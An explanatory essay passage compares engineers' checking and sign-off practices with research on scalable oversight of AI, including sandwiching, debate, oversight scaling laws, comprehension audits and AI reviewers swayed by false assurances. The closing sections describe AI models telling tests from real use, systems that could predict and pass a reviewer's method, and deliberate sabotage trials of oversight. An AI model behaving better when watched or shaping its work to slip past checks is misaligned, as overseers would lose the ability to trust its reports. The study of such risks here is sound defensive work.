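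## What this suggests about overseeing AI at scale

A senior estimator can correct a trainee's takeoff because the estimator knows how to do one. AI safety researchers worry about cases where the people checking an AI's work could not have done it as well as the AI did. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

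Checking AI-generated estimates is usually a milder version of this. A competent engineer can verify any single live load, but there may be thousands to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that AI laboratories will also face the milder version first, because AI will produce more work than people have time to read, and will do so long before it produces work that experts can't understand.

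### How researchers study the problem

Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, first proposed by Ajeya Cotra, in which the model knows more about the task than the participants but less than experts. The participants have to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the researchers then check their answers against the experts'.

The participants answered exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU and questions about short stories from another called QuALITY. The stories were around 5,000 words long, and participants had five minutes per story question, too little time to read the story. For both sets of questions, they could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

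| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but the evidence is thin. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded the best one from each because that person outscored the model without its help. The others saw the right answer after every question, but engineers don't get that feedback after sealing a calculation. Even when the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions.

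Newer work finds much less benefit from adding a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, on questions about specialist knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time. Letting people answer when the model was unsure raised this to 69.3%.

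People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so sending exactly those questions to people would have brought accuracy to about 78%. But the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence could not be used to pick out those questions. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped mainly when the model was right. When it was wrong, people improved by only 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

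Splitting a question into parts, and having people answer the parts the model was unsure about, improved accuracy by 25 points on story questions but did not improve deception detection. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the parts dealt with what a conversation was about, not whether the AI was being deceptive in it. A reviewer can check a takeoff line by line, but checking an agent's conduct this way may not reveal a problem, because each step can look harmless.

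Debate is another proposed method, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific developments. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement.

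That is a real gain, but judges would be right half the time by guessing between the two answers. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall was not quite statistically significant.

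An engineer who reads only an agent's own report is like a judge with a single adviser. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2024 study of such advisers, in which judges agreed more often with the more capable ones and became less accurate. A better-written calculation report could affect an engineer the same way.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game and gave each side an Elo score, the rating used in chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect about one point from eleven games. They modelled a chain in which each trusted AI supervises a stronger one. For a 400-point gap, their model gives success rates of 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 10.0% in a game about flaws hidden in code. These are theoretical results for simple games,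 but they suggest that success depends heavily on the task.

*Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight method in production. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most oversight research consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Engineers have signed off on real projects for decades, so their practices are a useful comparison even though their problem is easier.

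### A person who can answer for the work

Responsible charge requires an engineer to understand the work as well as sign it. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, a preprint from August 2026, Samsami points out that the NCEES definition includes being able to answer questions about the decisions made. Comprehension audits would apply a similar test to AI laboratories.

An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people who directed it for up to about 90 minutes. Those people would have to explain the design, code and results without asking an AI for the answers. They would get little notice, because the audit is meant to test what they understood when they approved the work. If they failed, the laboratory would have to hold back any system that depends on the research until they had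 filled the gap in their understanding.

A team would pass if every important question had at least one member who could answer it, while an engineer's seal makes one person responsible for the whole document. The team standard is more realistic for a large project, but it may leave nobody in charge of how the parts fit together. Samsami warns that this problem can arise when several AI agents pass work to each other. Suppose one agent labels a lobby as an office and a second correctly looks up the live load for an office. The second agent's owner will find nothing wrong with its work unless somebody has told them to check the label.

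The audits also would not require anyone to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry understands. That concession is sensible, but a structural engineer would have to be able to explain why a beam holds its load.

The proposal still needs a trial. It relies partly on Mosier's finding that people who feel accountable check more, but assigning accountability to the airline pilots described earlier did not significantly improve their performance. Someone can also understand exactly how an agent chooses live loads and still fail to notice when it has chosen a wrong one.

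### Grading checks by what an error can reach

Highway engineers give the most dangerous structures the most independent check. To decide how closely to check an AI agent, Samsami suggests looking at what it may read and, above all, what it may change. An agent that drafts comments on a specification can do little harm before a person reads them, but one that updates the project's shared drawings can pass an error to every contractor using them. A bridge's category rarely changes once it is built, but a firm would have to grade an agent again whenever it gave the agent a new permission.

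Legal categories may not match the engineering risk. Samsami finds that software for assessing a bridge's condition falls outside the high-risk tier of the EU's AI Act, because the Act's list of critical infrastructure does not include structures. Software that assigns work to a construction crew based on individual behaviour, however, is in the high-risk tier. US federal rules do not mention AI in bridge inspection, but they require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part.

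### Three layers of checks on a structural design

Independent recomputation is probably the easiest of these practices to automate. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written request into a beam, truss or frame and checks it in three layers (*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*).

The first layer tests the solver, the program that calculates forces and movement, on ten standard problems, two for each of five types of structure. For simple beams, the solver must come within 1% of the textbook answer. For harder structures, it generally has to come within 2–3% of the results from a model built in another program, ANSYS. After any change, the solver must pass all ten tests again before anyone uses it.

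The second layer checks the description of the structure. Software confirms that the description includes joints, at least one support restraint and properly applied loads. The system then draws the structure with its dimensions, supports and loads, and runs the solver only after the user confirms the drawing. This step is meant to catch misreadings such as mistaking the length of a whole beam for the length of one span.

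The third layer compares the results with design limits. A simply supported beam may sag by no more than 1/250 of its span, so a 10-metre beam may sag up to 40 millimetres. Other checks cover stress in the material and how slender a truss's compression members are. For each failed check, the software records the actual value, the limit and the size of the excess.

The language model then gets these failures as instructions. If a beam sags 21% too much, for example, the model must use a deeper section or a stronger material, and must not make the section smaller. The solver and checks run again, for up to ten rounds. Once the design passes, a second process can try to improve it by adjusting its weakest aspect while keeping the span and load fixed.

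Luo and colleagues ran 44 design problems ten times each, with and without this feedback:

| Structure | Compliant without feedback | Compliant with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beam | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 56.8% | 98.6% |

A single prompt, a single agent with tools and a team of five agents all reached 56.8% without the feedback. Adding agents did not help, but giving them the exact results from the solver and the design-limit checks did. This supports engineers' preference for checking work by a separate method rather than asking the same person or model to look again.

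About six of the 440 runs with feedback still failed, all on frames whose layout needed changing, which the system can't do. It marked each run as failed and listed the remaining problems, which is much safer for a reviewer than a report that looks finished but contains an error.

The same software guided the repairs and evaluated the final designs, so the 98.6% shows only that the model can satisfy that software. It does not show that an independent engineer would approve the designs. Luo and colleagues leave a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work.

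### What the three layers would miss

The system takes the load as given, so a wrong room use would pass all three layers. In the office lobby example, the dead load is 70 psf, and somebody might enter a live load of 50 psf instead of 100. The solver would correctly analyse a total of 120 psf, the drawing would show the load the user asked for, and the beam would meet every limit. But a beam that sags 38 millimetres over a 10-metre span under that load would sag about 54 under the correct 170 psf, well over the limit of 40.

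The second process could make such an error more dangerous. On average, this process and the repairs reduced material by 5.8%, and the lowest safety factor in each design fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. Removing unnecessary material is good engineering if the load is right, but some of that material might have made up for a mistake in the load.

The second layer's automatic tests are also weak. One rule requires a structure to have at least one restraint, and a beam with an extra support at its free end, the mistake described earlier in tests of beam calculations, would satisfy it. The user would have to catch the mistake by looking at the drawing. Luo and colleagues scripted the user's confirmations in their tests, so the results don't show how often a real person would notice.

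The limits they list apply mainly to whole members, while the Hyatt walkways and the Florida bridge failed at connections. A firm could add a check on connections and a second check that compares each live load with the room's name on the architect's plan. The second check would catch the lobby error unless the plan was wrong or out of date.

### Matching the check to the work

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, offers a way to decide which checks a job needs. The framework divides a job into small units and records for each one what the result must achieve, how someone will check it, and what happens if the evidence is not good enough. It has five types of arrangement, which might apply to an estimate as follows:

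| Type | Basis for accepting the result | Possible use in an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | A fixed test of every AI output | Comparing each live load with the code's value for the room name |
| B | A score calibrated on a checked sample | Measuring hundreds of similar flats with one version of a tool |
| C | A named person's recorded decision | Deciding whether a space is an office or a lobby |
| D | An established program, with no AI output replacing its result | Solving the frame |
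| E | Work without AI | Measuring a room on site |

Tan does not rank these from weak to strong, because each provides a different kind of assurance. A type A test covers every output but only the property it tests. For example, the test that compares live loads with room names would accept 50 psf for a lobby that the plan labels an office. The software would apply the test correctly, but the test would not show whether the floor is strong enough for the people who will use it.

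A person's approval under type C establishes who made the decision, but Tan warns that "Human authority does not imply human correctness". Type B, like acceptance sampling, needs a series of similar jobs and a fixed version of the AI.

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI wrote a program to draw the part, and the result passed all 23 geometric checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked acceptable. But Tan had decided in advance how much evidence to require that the answer would hold if the solver divided the part into smaller pieces. There wasn't enough, so the stress criteria went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing automatically.

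A rule like that might have helped the designers of Sleipner A, whose program divided the critical walls into pieces that were too large. Still, Tan designed the framework and ran this one demonstration, and doesn't claim that it saves time or makes a whole project safe. Recording all this for every unit could take longer than doing a small job by hand.

### Approving a tool before use

Engineers trust the evidence about established structural software, so they do not redo its arithmetic on each project. Tan distinguishes several claims that people often confuse. A solver may solve its equations correctly, have a good record against known results, and be formally qualified, yet still give a dangerous answer because the engineer gave it an unsuitable model.

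Aviation has a formal process for qualifying software tools, set out in a standard called DO-330. Developers of aircraft software need to qualify a tool before they use it to replace or reduce a required step without checking its output. This means showing evidence that the tool is reliable enough for that use. The more harm an undetected tool error could do, the more evidence they need.

The same bargain could work for AI estimates, but language models are harder to qualify than solvers. Solvers give repeatable answers, while the models in the StructureClaw tests were inconsistent. A provider may also replace the model behind a tool, so a firm that qualified the tool in March could be using a different model in June.

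A firm could start with a narrow task, such as assigning live loads to rooms. It could collect several hundred rooms from past projects, have engineers confirm the correct live load for each from the plans, and test every new version of the AI on these rooms before staff use it. Under the sampling rule given earlier, 299 random rooms without an error would support an error rate below 1%, but only for similar buildings and drawings. The firm should also keep the AI from accessing the confirmed loads, since it could otherwise pass the test by looking them up.

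### Do AI checkers share people's weaknesses?

When there is too much AI output for people to check, another AI could check it. However, *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a study of software security, suggests that AI checkers can be too trusting in much the same way as people.

Researchers gave language models pairs of code samples, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed, along with notes from an automatic analysis tool. Some notes were false. A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing. The study covered 916 pairs, eleven model set-ups and 16,572 audits.

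False assurances made several models miss real flaws, lowering detection by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%.

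When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify every claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually detect false assurances when it checked. But an assurance that all was well gave it no reason to check, much as Skitka's students missed events when their automated aid stayed silent. This pattern did not hold for every model. One disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and another was little affected by either.

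Telling a model to treat the tool's notes as unverified initially raised its accuracy by 18 points when the notes gave false assurances. On new code samples, the gain was about 7 points and no longer statistically significant. Having the model answer before it saw the notes, a remedy that looks promising for people, raised accuracy by only 5 points.

Verifying the claims in a separate step worked better. The model first checked each claim against the code, then did the audit with a list of the claims the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but that could have been chance.

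Nobody has run this experiment with structural calculations, but the set-up is similar. An AI reviewer that reads "all code checks passed" may not check what the room is for. A firm could have the reviewer find the room's use on the plan and look up the load for that use before giving it the first system's result.

Checking an estimate with a model from another company helps less than it might seem. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models which found that their errors overlap substantially, and that the overlap is high among the larger and more accurate models even when they come from different companies. As with two human checkers, agreement between two models is weak evidence if the same misleading label would lead both to the same error.

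### Three objections to human sign-off

Ben Green, who has studied government use of algorithms, doubts that requiring human review achieves much. In Samsami's summary of his argument, such rules make people responsible for an algorithm when they lack the information, time or standing to control it, which gives the system legitimacy without real control. *READY or Not* (2026) similarly warns of false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking a rule requires.

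The Florida bridge review illustrates Green's point, since the reviewer certified the plans without checking the joints. An engineer has powers that many reviewers of government algorithms lack, including the power to refuse to seal a document. But that power does little good if the engineer can't tell that something is wrong, or if the fee doesn't cover the checking needed to find out.

Green proposes that an organisation should have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it. He does not conclude that people should leave decisions to algorithms. The professional texts on AI described earlier mostly require a check but not evidence that it catches errors. A firm could gather that evidence by planting errors and recording how many its reviewers find.

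The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises a different concern, which is that a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

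Software contracts add to this worry, because a licence like Timberline's can limit the maker's liability to the licence fee. The surveyor who signs an AI estimate may then take the blame for a tool the firm chose and a deadline a manager set.

There is a good reply to Elish's objection in many engineering cases. The engineers in the Hyatt case could easily have found the problem, so it was reasonable to hold them responsible. Employers and insurers can also share the cost, and RICS requires firms themselves to assess the tool and its supplier. The objection is strongest where the signer had no realistic chance of finding the error, for example because an agent kept no record of the live loads it chose.

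Samsami objects that laws and professional rules require human oversight "without being sized", that is, without specifying how much work one person can review. Samsami argues that an organisation should state its review capacity as a number, compare it with the volume of AI output, and let an auditor test the result.

The risk-based check described earlier takes 4.2 hours for a 500-line takeoff, so a reviewer with 30 hours a week for checking can do about seven. If the firm produces 20 such takeoffs a week, it needs 84 hours of checking, or three reviewers. With only one reviewer, the firm can calculate in advance that each takeoff will get an hour and a half, about a third of the time the check requires.

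A single ratio would be hard to write into a national rule, since 500 carpet lines and 500 connection designs need very different amounts of time, but a firm can still set and record its own. Hours alone don't show whether the reviewer finds errors. *READY or Not* proposes reporting the reliability, review burden and running cost of a particular combination of people and AI. That would answer Samsami better than a headcount, because it would show both how much checking took place and how good the results were.

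### Where engineering has an advantage

Engineers can check an AI's answer against something outside the AI. A building code gives the live load for a lobby, and a surveyor can measure a room or test a sample of concrete. Structures also have safety margins, so the lobby floor designed for an office load would probably have stood.

Many tasks given to AI lack these protections. No code book lists the right conclusion of a policy analysis or the best next experiment, and experts may reasonably disagree about both. Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions partly because they are easy to score, and they give this as one reason not to rely on their result for more capable systems. Software may also have no equivalent of a safety margin, since a single missing condition can leave a system open to attack.

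But some AI work is easier to check than a lobby floor. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step rather than a sample. As with Tan's type A tests, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, though this may take a few minutes even when the proof runs to thousands of lines.

Random checks work less well for overseeing AI if the system behaves differently when it detects a check. A dip sample works because the unchecked lines are, on average, like the checked ones. This is true of an ordinary takeoff program, which makes the same mistakes whether or not a reviewer will look. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release can miss dangerous capabilities. If a system behaves better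 in tests, even 299 clean test results are weak evidence of its error rate in real use.

Reviewers can reduce this problem by sampling real work after the system has finished it, because the system can no longer change what it did. Sampling still misses errors that the reviewer's method can't detect, and a system that can predict the method might produce work that passes it. Reviewers can make this harder by using several methods and not announcing which one they will apply.

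An organisation can also test its checks against deliberate faults. *Comprehension Audits* describes a proposal in which a laboratory instructs an AI to sabotage experiments and sees whether normal oversight catches the sabotage. This resembles planting errors in a takeoff, but the detection rate for mistyped quantities would be weak evidence about faults designed to escape notice. Even a good result applies only to the kinds of sabotage the laboratory thought to try.
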